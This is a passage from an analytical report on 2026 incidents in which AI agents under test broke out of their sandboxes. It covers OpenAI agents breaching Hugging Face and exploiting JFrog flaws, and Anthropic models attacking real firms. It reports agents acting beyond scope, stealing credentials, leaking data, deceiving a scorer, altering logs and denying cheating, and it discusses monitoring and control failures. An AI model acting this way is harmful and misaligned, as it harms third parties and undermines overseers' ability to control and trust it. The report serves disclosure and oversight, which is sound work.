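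In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy takes a stricter view, calling it a matter of "basic control measures" to keep models off the internet during tests. Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing firm Gray Swan, is more sympathetic and suspects that even a company following every existing best practice would need new ones. TNW's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) notes that Irregular has a stake in the debate, since its own misconfigurations let models out. That is a reason to treat its advice cautiously, but it doesn't rebut the argument about measurement. AISI, which does not sell tests, had also given its agents internet access for realism.

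Two other comments in the debate do little to support the case for access. Federico Charosky of the security firm Quorum Cyber told Insurance Journal that models are already being tested on the internet, "intentionally or not". This describes the problem without giving a reason to accept it. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro of SentinelOne, another security firm, warned that there may be victims nobody knows about. If so, the extent of the harm from online testing is still unknown, which makes it hard to call the risk acceptable.

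The realism argument for internet access is strongest for tests of a whole attack campaign, where finding information about the target is part of the skill. It is much weaker for a benchmark like ExploitGym, which supplies the vulnerable program and everything needed to run it. AISI wanted internet access mainly so that agents could download tools, and a stored collection of tools could meet much of that need. Access can also spoil the results, as when Kimi K3 looked up the benchmark's solutions on GitHub. The risk isn't small, since AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs (about 8 per cent).

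The rules have moved towards keeping tests offline unless there is a good reason to connect them. Anthropic will consider internet access for a partner's test of an unreleased model if both can show that they would reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a strict list of permitted destinations where possible, with any necessary traffic passing through a monitored gateway. An unnamed source told Semafor that Irregular had taken all its tests offline by early August and did not plan to reconnect them until it had a new way of containing the models.

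Irregular promised in August to publish an open white paper on how to run cyber evaluations securely, including standards for internet access. It appears not to have done so by early December. Calcalist's *We still have a lot to improve* describes a position paper the company published that month, but that paper is about how AI models are expert at sophisticated attacks yet perform poorly on simpler things.

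## Telling the vendor and the people affected

When a model exploits a vulnerability in another company's product or breaks into another company's systems, the lab's repairs protect only the lab. The vendor has to fix the vulnerability for every other customer, and the organisations that the model attacked need to know what it took from them. The software industry has long-standing rules for reporting vulnerabilities, but they assume that the finder hasn't attacked anyone.

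### How coordinated disclosure works

Coordinated disclosure means telling a software maker about a vulnerability privately and publishing after a fix or a deadline. The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 covers how the maker receives reports and publishes advisories, and a second standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers how it investigates and fixes the vulnerability in between. CERT/CC's guide to coordinated disclosure describes the whole process and the roles in it.

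A finder discovers the vulnerability and reports it to the vendor, the company that makes the product. The vendor reproduces it, develops a fix and tells customers to install it. Until then, both sides keep the details secret, which is called an embargo. The vendor then publishes an advisory, usually with a CVE number (a shared identifier for the vulnerability), and credits the finder. If the vendor doesn't answer, or several vendors' products have the same vulnerability, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can step in.

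The embargo exists because details help attackers as well as customers, and the deadline exists because a vendor under no pressure may leave customers exposed for years. CERT/CC's usual deadline is 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in other companies' software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a vulnerability and customers a further 30 days to install the fix before it publishes technical details. If attackers are already using the vulnerability, the vendor's deadline is seven days. Since 2025 the team has also named the affected product about a week after each report, without describing the vulnerability.

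The seven-day deadline matters most here because an embargo protects customers only while attackers don't know about the vulnerability. A model that has exploited a vulnerability during a test is an unusual attacker, and the rules don't specify whether it counts as an attacker.

### The vulnerabilities that OpenAI reported to JFrog

OpenAI was a customer running JFrog's package repository on its own machines. Its agents found the vulnerabilities by attacking that repository, and its staff reported them. Security researchers often test a product by attacking their own copy, so this part of the agents' work was less unusual than what they did to Hugging Face.

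OpenAI made its first report on July 6, the day after its responders found that somebody had taken over the repository. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), a blog post from July 27, calls the disclosure immediate. That is fair counting from the responders' discovery, but the agents had first used that vulnerability ten days before the report. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), they had used another vulnerability in the same product on May 26. OpenAI gives no separate date for reporting that one.

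OpenAI mentioned a zero-day in its public statement of July 21 but did not name the product. JFrog named the product on July 27, when it released new versions and published 13 advisories, eight high-severity and five medium-severity. Three weeks from first report to advisory is fast by the usual standards.

OpenAI gives a CVE number for only one of the repository vulnerabilities its agents used, the one in container images. Two others closely match descriptions in JFrog's advisories, though neither company has confirmed the match.

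| Where the vulnerability was | Agents' first known use | JFrog's advisory | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal of credentials | June 26 | July 27 | 31 |
| Handling of container images | July 9 | August 12 | 34 |
| Handling of software packages | July 13 | July 27 | 14 |

Customers who installed the July 27 release were therefore exposed to the container-image vulnerability for another 16 days. JFrog rated it medium severity, although OpenAI's agents had used it to replace a trusted file in the repository with their own.

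JFrog added to its post on August 5 that OpenAI was running "a fully patched system" less than two days after the first security event. This is true only if the first event was the July 4 outage and "fully patched" means patched against the vulnerabilities known at the time. OpenAI's report describes only workarounds for those days, and its agents soon regained internet access.

### What the product's other customers needed to know

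By July 6 OpenAI had a workaround that partly protected its own repository. JFrog's other self-hosting customers had no public advisory for another three weeks. In an ordinary case that delay would be reasonable, since telling every customer which routes to block also tells attackers where to look.

But on July 13, OpenAI's agents uploaded a package for attacking the repository to another company's storage service, under a user's account whose files were public. OpenAI began removing the public files only after the alert of July 19. For about six days, anyone who found them could have studied an attack for which JFrog had not yet published a fix.

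A lab in this position should treat the vulnerability as already exploited and tell the vendor so in its first report. It should also say where the model may have left copies of the attack. The vendor can then decide whether to send customers a workaround privately before the fix is ready. Sending one risks a leak, but the embargo already offers little protection if the attack is in a public account.

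Customers also needed to know that the vulnerabilities had been exploited. The July 27 security notice in JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases* warned that an attacker could combine several vulnerabilities into a critical attack if anonymous access was on, which it is not by default. The notice did not mention any actual exploitation. JFrog's blog post of the same day did, but an administrator deciding whether to upgrade that night is more likely to read the release notes.

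The emphasis on anonymous access may also have reassured too many people. MITRE's *CVE-2026-65921* and *CVE-2026-66014*, the public records of two of the July vulnerabilities, both describe an attacker with an ordinary, low-privilege account. OpenAI's agents had started from much the same position, with a shared credential for installing packages.

The official data had a similar gap. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-65616* (2026) reproduces the record that matches the credential vulnerability of June 26. An assessment added on the day of publication listed exploitation as "none", a month after the agents' attack and six days after OpenAI announced that its models had used a zero-day. Anyone using SSVC to decide what to patch first would have given the vulnerability too low a priority. NCSC's *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in JFrog Artifactory* (2026), a July 31 advisory from the Dutch cyber security centre,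 was more informative because it links to OpenAI's account of the incident as well as JFrog's pages.

JFrog's July advisories explain which version to install but not how to check for an earlier break-in. OpenAI could have helped because it knew what its agents had left behind. Its technical report describes such traces, including unexpected administrator accounts and add-ons, but came out 30 days after the July fixes.

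Publishing more detail sooner can also put customers who haven't upgraded at risk. On August 5, nine days after the advisory, OpenAI's Michael Dalton explained at the Black Hat conference how the credential vulnerability worked (noze, *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026*, 2026). The technical report explained the container-image vulnerability 14 days after its fix. Project Zero would normally have waited 30 days in both cases. A lab can publish the signs of an attack early, so that customers can search their logs, and wait to explain how the attack works until more of them have upgraded.

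Customers may have only days to install a fix before attackers exploit a vulnerability. JFrog published a fix for a later, critical vulnerability in the same product on August 28, and SecurityWeek reports that attackers began exploiting it within days. CISA added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on September 2, according to the Canadian Cyber Centre's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026). Nothing published links this vulnerability to OpenAI's tests.

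JFrog has since become more secretive. Customers now have to log in to get new self-hosted versions. When JFrog fixed several high-severity vulnerabilities on October 26, it withheld even their CVE numbers to protect customers who hadn't upgraded. But those customers then have to judge how urgent the upgrade is without knowing what it fixes. Attackers who obtain the old and new versions can compare them to work out what changed, so withholding details at best delays them.

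The number of fixes is itself a burden on customers. JFrog published 43 advisories for the repository between July 27 and August 28, on four dates. It had published eight in 2024 and none in 2025. Not all the new ones came from OpenAI, but OpenAI had been using its own models to search for vulnerabilities since the incident. More searches of this kind would give customers more upgrades to install.

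### Who gets the credit

JFrog says it credits the researchers behind each finding, but its July advisories name nobody, so the credit appears only in the CVE records. Several of its 2024 advisories did name researchers. The July batch included eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI's staff and, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-65922*, one credited to Uri Katz of the security firm Oligo. OpenAI's staff received credit again in August, for example for the low-severity vulnerability in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65926* (2026).

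These credits don't show which vulnerabilities the models found. MITRE's *CVE-2026-65923*, like other records from July, names an OpenAI employee as the finder and lists the means of discovery as "unknown". it-daily's *Before the Hugging Face Breach* noted that neither company had confirmed whether the vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI were the ones its models had used.

Crediting a person makes sense, because a vendor needs somebody who can confirm the finding and answer questions. But the CVE format also lets a vendor credit a tool. Crediting the model as a tool, with a note that it had used the vulnerability on a live system, would have given customers useful information without treating the model as an employee.

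### What the labs' own policies cover

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published policies for reporting vulnerabilities in other companies' software. OpenAI's outbound coordinated disclosure policy, introduced in June 2025, covers vulnerabilities that OpenAI finds by reviewing code and ones it comes across while using other companies' products. The JFrog vulnerabilities count as found through product use, even though OpenAI found them by accident. The policy favours private disclosure and initially set no fixed deadline.

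Anthropic's policy for vulnerabilities that Claude discovers sets a default deadline of 90 days, and normally allows another 45 days after a fix before technical details are published. A fixed deadline gives a slow vendor a reason to act and lets other customers predict when they will hear about the vulnerability. Having no fixed deadline works well when the vendor responds quickly, as JFrog did, but doesn't protect customers if the vendor is slow.

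Both policies seem designed for a lab that has found a vulnerability and attacked nobody with it. The accidental discovery itself causes little difficulty, but the policies lack duties for a lab whose own model has already used the vulnerability. Those duties could include meeting a shorter deadline, telling customers that an attack has happened, and helping them find traces of it.

Disclosure policies also offer little guidance on Anthropic's four incidents. Its models got into real companies mostly through basic weaknesses in the companies' own systems. In those cases there is no vendor to prepare a patch and no wider group of customers to protect by keeping the weakness quiet, so the affected company needs to be told at once.

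### Bug-bounty rules and what the models did

A company that runs a bug bounty invites outsiders to attack its systems within limits. These limits are similar across programmes, and the table compares them with what models did in 2026.

| Usual rule | What models did | Who can follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in scope | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face; Anthropic's models attacked real companies, under prompts that set no limits | The model, if the lab states the scope |
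| Stop once you have shown the flaw | Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that its target was real, and carried on; Anthropic's research model stopped | The model, with the lab ready to end the run |
| Leave other people's data alone | OpenAI's agents downloaded a 731 MB private file and copied other private data to public pages | The model, with the lab ready to end the run |
| Report promptly to the owner | OpenAI's agents reported their findings to one another | The lab |
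| Keep the details private until a fix | OpenAI's agents stored attack files in a public account | The lab, by containing the model |

The first three rules concern conduct during the attack, and they apply well to AI models. A lab can write them into the prompt, train the model to follow them and end any run in which the model breaks them. The rule about stopping would have made a large difference in the Opus 4.7 case. It would also take very little away from a test, since access to a stranger's database doesn't show whether the model can solve the task.

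The last two rules need someone who is still there after the run ends. A model under test usually has no way to contact a vendor, and nobody would want it to email strangers about vulnerabilities unprompted. It also can't agree to a programme's terms or lose a payment for breaking them. The lab chose to run the test and has the transcripts, so it has to do the reporting.

Bounty programmes usually offer safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. A company can make this promise only for its own systems. OpenAI could authorise attacks on its own copy of the repository, but neither OpenAI nor its models had permission from Hugging Face. Reporting the break-in afterwards did not make it authorised.

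The US Justice Department has instructed prosecutors since 2022 not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It defines such research as work done solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. A lab would struggle to show that these break-ins meet that definition, because the models were trying to finish a task and nobody had planned to test the victims' security. Safe harbour for researchers is therefore a poor guide to a lab's legal position, though it can be useful for deciding how an agent should behave.

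### Telling the organisations a model has attacked

Unlike a vulnerability report, a breach notice needs to tell the victim when the model got in, what it read or changed, which credentials it took and whether copies still exist. A lab can answer these questions unusually well because its transcripts record the model's commands and often its reasons. Hugging Face had to work much of this out from its own logs while OpenAI had the fuller account on its servers.

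Anthropic sent notices three days after identifying its first incidents, a short delay compared with the months they had gone unnoticed. But stolen credentials usually work until somebody revokes them, so a lab should send a brief warning as soon as it knows whom to warn, even if the details take longer. Anthropic said it was working with the two organisations it had reached to repair the damage. It also promised to publish a lightly redacted transcript of the run in which a model uploaded a malicious package, but withheld the other transcripts to protect the victims.

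One of the three organisations was hard to reach, which is also a common problem in vulnerability disclosure. If a company doesn't answer, its hosting provider or a national incident response team may have a working contact. Platforms can also deal with many affected people at once. Anthropic told PyPI about the package and gave it technical signs to look for, and AISI worked through GitHub.

Owners of exposed credentials are easier to overlook because nobody broke into their systems to get the credentials. OpenAI's agents used exposed tokens belonging to Hugging Face users, and they also used one person's leaked login to store their files on another company's storage service. Later they took from Hugging Face's systems what OpenAI describes as dozens of third-party API keys, which let one program use another company's service.

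OpenAI's technical report describes contacting Hugging Face about credentials and working with other affected companies, but it doesn't mention notifying the individual owners of the credentials. Someone who leaves a credential in public bears part of the blame, but they can't replace it if they don't know it's exposed, and the next person to find it may be a criminal. The simplest solution is to send a list of the exposed credentials to the company that issued them, which can revoke them and contact the owners. Hugging Face's general advice on July 16 that users replace their tokens helped, but people are more likely to act on a message that names their own account.

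The agents made this harder by uploading stolen secrets and results to public pages, sometimes unencrypted, so neither company could be sure who else had seen them. According to noze, Hugging Face replaced all its infrastructure credentials, including those for clusters the agents never reached. That takes a lot of work, but it is safer than replacing only the credentials known to be stolen.

OpenAI's new response plan is meant to settle who decides on notifying affected parties "where appropriate", a phrase that leaves room for delay. A stricter rule would require notice whenever a model has used someone's system or credential without permission, leaving only the wording and the order of the calls to judgement. Reports to governments are a separate duty with their own deadlines.

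### A way for models to report flaws

All these notices would go out sooner if the model told the lab about a flaw before exploiting it. One proposal is to give every agent under test a tool for reporting flaws to staff, and some credit for using it.

The beginning of the JFrog case supports this. The agent that started the message board was missing a file that engineers had forgotten to load. At Black Hat, OpenAI's Eric Wallace described the agent's thinking as "Maybe I could reach out to another agent". It had a legitimate fault to report, and with a reporting tool its note might have gone to someone who could load the file. That would not have removed the vulnerabilities, but the agents might have had less reason to look for them.

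Some evidence, including Anthropic's replays of an impossible task, suggests that models use an exit when they have one. Gomez (2025), in *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*, tested ten models in a fictional scenario that tempts a model to commit blackmail. A channel that guaranteed a pause and an independent review cut the blackmail rate from about 39 per cent to about 1 per cent. That scenario is very different from finding a flaw in a test server, so the result is stronger evidence for giving models an exit in general than for giving them one in this case.

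However, AISI's models often did not acknowledge that they had tried to cheat when asked after a run. A model that expects a flaw to help it pass may not report it, so the proposal includes credit for reporting.

Credit is also the weakest part of the proposal. Awarding points for reports gives a model an incentive to look for flaws instead of doing the task, and perhaps to create a flaw and then report it. OpenAI has already seen out-of-bounds probing increase in training after such behaviour earned rewards. Bug bounties have a milder version of this problem, since people submit many worthless reports in the hope of payment. With tens of thousands of agents, even a low rate of false reports would overwhelm the staff who check them.

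Removing the penalty for reporting a fault is probably safer than adding a bonus. If an agent reports a fault and stops, the lab could leave the run out of the score, check the environment and try again. A model could still use such reports to avoid hard tasks, so staff would need to watch for reports that concentrate on difficult but solvable problems. Deliberate searches for flaws can take place in separate, closely watched runs where searching is the task, as Anthropic asks of its partners. An agent in an ordinary test then gains nothing by searching for flaws.

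If agents can read one another's reports, they can use the reporting tool to exchange messages, and if it accepts long free text or files, an agent could use it to send data out of the sandbox. A short form that only staff can read would avoid most of these problems. Submitting the form should also pause the run automatically, because an agent that reports a way out overnight could otherwise use it before anyone reads the report.

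## Keeping the record and reporting to authorities, investigators and the public

Vendors, victims, investigators and regulators all ask a lab what happened, often months later, when the test machines are gone and staff remember the events differently. The lab can answer reliably only if it kept a record at the time. Laws written mostly for other kinds of accidents determine what the lab must disclose and how soon.

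### What belongs in the record

A usable record of an event includes the model version, the prompt and its stated scope, the safeguards in force, the environment version, the full transcript, the network logs, the kind of flaw, the systems touched, the scores affected, and each decision with its time. Several disputes about the 2026 incidents are essentially about one of these items.

The model version is a good example. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI said Astra, its next model, was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI also reports that one of the models that attacked the company's own systems on July 19 came from the same family as Astra but had different later training. The two statements are compatible, and anybody deciding how far to trust Astra would want to know both.

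A benchmark's name isn't enough to identify the environment either. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's version of ExploitGym left out the published benchmark's check on how the model obtained the flag. The agents had read the ExploitGym paper and spent days looking for ways around a check that wasn't there. If the record listed only "ExploitGym", their behaviour would be very hard to understand.

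Investigators need the prompt to tell whether the model was given any rules and whether its action broke them. Other people need to know the kind of flaw, the systems touched and the scores affected in order to act. A lab can share all three without explaining how the attack worked, and the exploit itself should go in a restricted annex.

Decisions are the easiest part of the record to lose because they aren't logged automatically. The entry should include who made the decision, what they knew and why they made it. If the June 27 responders had written two lines explaining why the ExploitGym run could continue, the leaders who handled the repair a week later might have read about the message board.

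The table shows such a record for the ExploitGym runs that led to the Hugging Face breach, based on what OpenAI, Hugging Face and the outside investigators have published.

| Item | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Models | An internal research model (about 95% of the agents in the attack) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5%); a third model on July 19 | How OpenAI trained the research model |
| Prompt and scope | Agents were to use only the specified vulnerability and would fail otherwise | The exact prompt |
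| Safeguards | No cyber classifiers, product instructions or auto-review; no monitoring of reasoning | Why the monitoring did not cover these runs |
| Environment | Tens of thousands of agents with a shared package repository; no check on how they got the flag | The exact number of agents and the budget each had |
| Transcripts | About 30 verbatim excerpts of reasoning, plus paraphrases | The transcripts |
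| Network logs | A table of events with times | The logs |
| Kind of flaw | Vulnerabilities in the repository and in Hugging Face's data processing; excessive permissions | Which of the vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI's staff its models found |
| Systems touched | 41 Hugging Face servers, OpenAI's own clusters, accounts on other services | The names of some of those services |
| Scores affected | None | Which results OpenAI discarded or corrected |
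| Decisions | Run continued June 27; restarted July 7; stopped from 17:37 on July 19 | Who decided on June 27 and July 7, and on what grounds |

Some of the gaps are reasonable, because the logs contain stolen credentials and the unnamed services may have asked to stay unnamed. The missing prompt is harder to defend. Companies can use ExploitGym's standard prompts or write their own, so outsiders can't look up the one that was used. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out the omission on the day the reports appeared, and OpenAI did not respond to a question about it.

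In one case, Anthropic released the transcript of the run in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package. This lets readers judge the run for themselves, which is valuable because Anthropic has since changed its interpretation. In July it said that the model appeared to believe it was in a simulation, but in September it said it should not have made such a strong claim from the model's words alone.

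### Keeping logs out of the model's reach

An agent that controls a machine can change the logs stored on it. Wijk and colleagues found small alterations in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, and they note that a more thorough alteration might have left no trace.

The investigators also couldn't rule out that agents had deleted or edited much of the message board before OpenAI copied it on July 20, a day after agents had regained administrator access to the repository that held it. The investigators think this is unlikely, since the agents had little reason to do it.

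Some problems with the records were unrelated to tampering. The transcripts gave a start and an end time for each run but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct those times in the time available. The investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Most transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity, partly because containers restarted during the run.

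A log kept outside the sandbox avoids most of this. The harness or the network equipment sends each action as it happens to separate storage, which timestamps new entries and allows no edits or deletions. The credentials for that storage should exist nowhere in the research environment, where agents could find them. On July 19, the secrets that OpenAI's agents read included credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool.

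METR argued in October that companies should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure, because models have begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. Two weeks later it reported that one of its staff and a Redwood Research employee had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had also found several in Anthropic's systems in March. Moving logs to another system is therefore not enough, and someone also has to test whether that system is more secure.

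### The outside investigation at OpenAI

OpenAI agreed on July 29 to let Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigate on its premises. The investigation was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, extending it to six. The extra visits substantially changed the evidence they had. At first they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the third visit they also had 1,196 transcripts selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

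To check how much was missing from their transcripts, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

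The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what their instructions were, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question.

Everything else was out of scope, including whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, or the company's own investigation and repairs. The period they could study began on June 26, so it included the June 27 advice to let the run continue and the July 7 restart, but neither fell under any of the seven questions.

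The investigators also could not run experiments on the main model, which OpenAI had closed to its own researchers too. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. According to a statement at the front of the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

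Critics said the team was far too small and its remit far too narrow. Some objected to using GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, since it had taken part in the attack. Others argued that a report can't be independent if the company controls the redactions, the data and the invitation to the next investigation. They compared this arrangement unfavourably with government investigations of plane crashes.

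The investigators had partly conceded the last point in their report. They wrote that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, that they knew a harsh experience might discourage labs from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They still stood by their conclusions, and said that OpenAI had been forthcoming and had set a strong precedent.

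The critics seem right about the arrangement, but there is little sign that it distorted the findings. A company using redactions to protect its image would hardly have left in the accounts of 700 agents attacking another firm and of extensive efforts to deceive a scorer. The narrow scope did more harm because it left OpenAI as the only source for what its staff knew and decided, the subject on which the company has the most to lose.

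OpenAI also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, one of several experts assisting its outside lawyers, to validate key findings. This may well have made OpenAI's account more accurate. But work done for lawyers is often legally confidential, so the public can check little of it.

### From single visits to standing access

The terms outsiders work under have improved quickly. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it was under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. In August, OpenAI could redact the investigators' report, but it had agreed from the start that they could describe the terms they worked under.

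Anthropic's agreement with METR about its four incidents is more generous than OpenAI's was. It runs for eight weeks, and the two organizations can extend it. The agreement allows METR to see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with METR. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. Anthropic's incidents involved seven runs, compared with more than a thousand in OpenAI's, so METR has far more time for each transcript.

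In October Anthropic went from a single investigation to standing access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that a METR team has begun to receive access like an employee's and will publish its risk assessments. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

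OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. What the company announced on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, was a pilot with four organisations, each with its own subject:

- METR studies misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed, and is due to test those monitors again.
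- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking at whether models try to subvert their developers' controls.
- Transluce, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, has six weeks to review the company's internal alignment tests.
- Goodfire analyses what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short, but welcomes it because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the four choices are credible.

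Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, suggest how such an arrangement would work after an incident. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential to the deal. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

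That condition is a nuisance for a study of a model's behaviour, but it could seriously impede an incident investigation. No transcript records why an on-call responder let a run continue, so an investigator has to ask the responder. Under Apollo's terms, the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm the answer. At Anthropic, staff are encouraged to talk to METR as they would to colleagues, and the announced redaction categories don't seem to cover an ordinary operational mistake.

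There is no agreed standard for this record-keeping and reporting. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that nobody has settled what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report or who should pay them. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. A partnership of this size will test Anthropic's rule that evaluators should not depend on it financially.

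### How the labs publish their cases

OpenAI now publishes individual reports of its agents' misbehaviour. Fortune counted 19 by October 16 in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). Most of the events dated from May or June, before the Hugging Face breach, but the public learned of most of them only after it. A series of reports is much more useful than a single large one because outsiders can look for patterns, including in cases where nothing serious happened.

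A series of reports can also mislead if readers don't know how the company chose the cases. Nineteen reports could cover every incident, or only the 19 that staff found first or were most willing to publish. In September, Anthropic promised a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, "with clear criteria for what we report and when". The criteria matter more than the schedule because, if Anthropic follows them, readers will be able to tell whether a month with few reports had fewer incidents or Anthropic published a smaller share of them.

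AISI released the prompts from its July incident, while OpenAI's record does not include prompts. The release was especially useful because the quality of AISI's prompts was in dispute. Other evaluators can compare the wording with their own prompts and perhaps find the same mistake before a model does.

Early reports will contain errors, and both OpenAI and Anthropic corrected theirs several times. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that this isn't a failure as long as companies don't change their claims silently: "A dated correction preserves what the organizations knew, what changed, and why." Anthropic did this when it corrected the number of systems its research model had entered.

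### What the law requires

A blog post does not satisfy a legal duty to report. The four most relevant sets of rules differ in what they count as an incident.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The code of practice that accompanies the Act, published in July 2025, sets deadlines for companies that sign it, including OpenAI and Anthropic. An initial report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. These deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved. The code also calls for reports to cover the chain of events, the model, the harm and an analysis of the cause,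 most of which a lab would already have if it kept a record like the one above. Companies are expected to keep their documentation for at least five years.

Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to report vulnerabilities in their products that are being actively exploited. A maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. All of these go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The first two deadlines also apply to severe incidents that affect a product's security.

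California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds of incident. Two require death or bodily injury, one from stolen or altered model weights and the other from loss of control of a model. The third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, even if no harm results.

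New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended act uses similar definitions but sets a deadline of 72 hours. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The table applies each of them to the Hugging Face breach, counting from July 20, when OpenAI found evidence that its models were involved.

| Rule | Would it require a report? | Deadline |
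|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach, if the Act covers the models | July 25 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Not in July; today, possibly, but from JFrog | 24 hours after JFrog knew of the exploitation |
| California's SB 53 | Doubtful | August 4, if it counts |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not yet in force; doubtful for the same reason | July 23, if it counted |

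How the EU code applies is uncertain because the AI Act exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market, and OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product, also took part, which makes the case for reporting much stronger. However, the European Commission could not fine providers of such models in July, because its power to do so began on August 2.

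JFrog could have argued either way about whether the attack by OpenAI's agents counted as active exploitation under the Cyber Resilience Act. The Act defines active exploitation as use by a "malicious actor" without the system owner's permission, and it exempts good-faith testing. OpenAI was running the test and owned the copy of the repository that its agents attacked, but it had not permitted the attack. A cautious maker would still send the warning, because the agents later used the repository to reach other people's systems.

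SB 53 comes closest to requiring a report, through its last category of incident. The agents tried to deceive a scorer, and ExploitGym tests hacking rather than deception, so the law's exemption for tests probably doesn't apply. But OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool an automated grader and not the company, and that a breach with limited damage doesn't demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The public couldn't easily find out which view OpenAI took, because SB 53 exempts these reports from public records requests and the state's first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027. Anthropic's four incidents are even further from the reporting threshold, because its models didn't try to hide what they had done.

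The reporting thresholds suit catastrophes much better than warning signs. On July 5, OpenAI's responders discovered that somebody had taken administrator control of a server in its research environment. No one outside the company had yet suffered serious harm, so neither state law would have required a report. The EU code might have, if OpenAI had treated this as a serious breach by its model. That report would have been due on July 10, the day before agents first took credentials from Hugging Face's servers. Somebody at OpenAI would have had to write down what had happened and why, though a regulator could hardly have intervened overnight.

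### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

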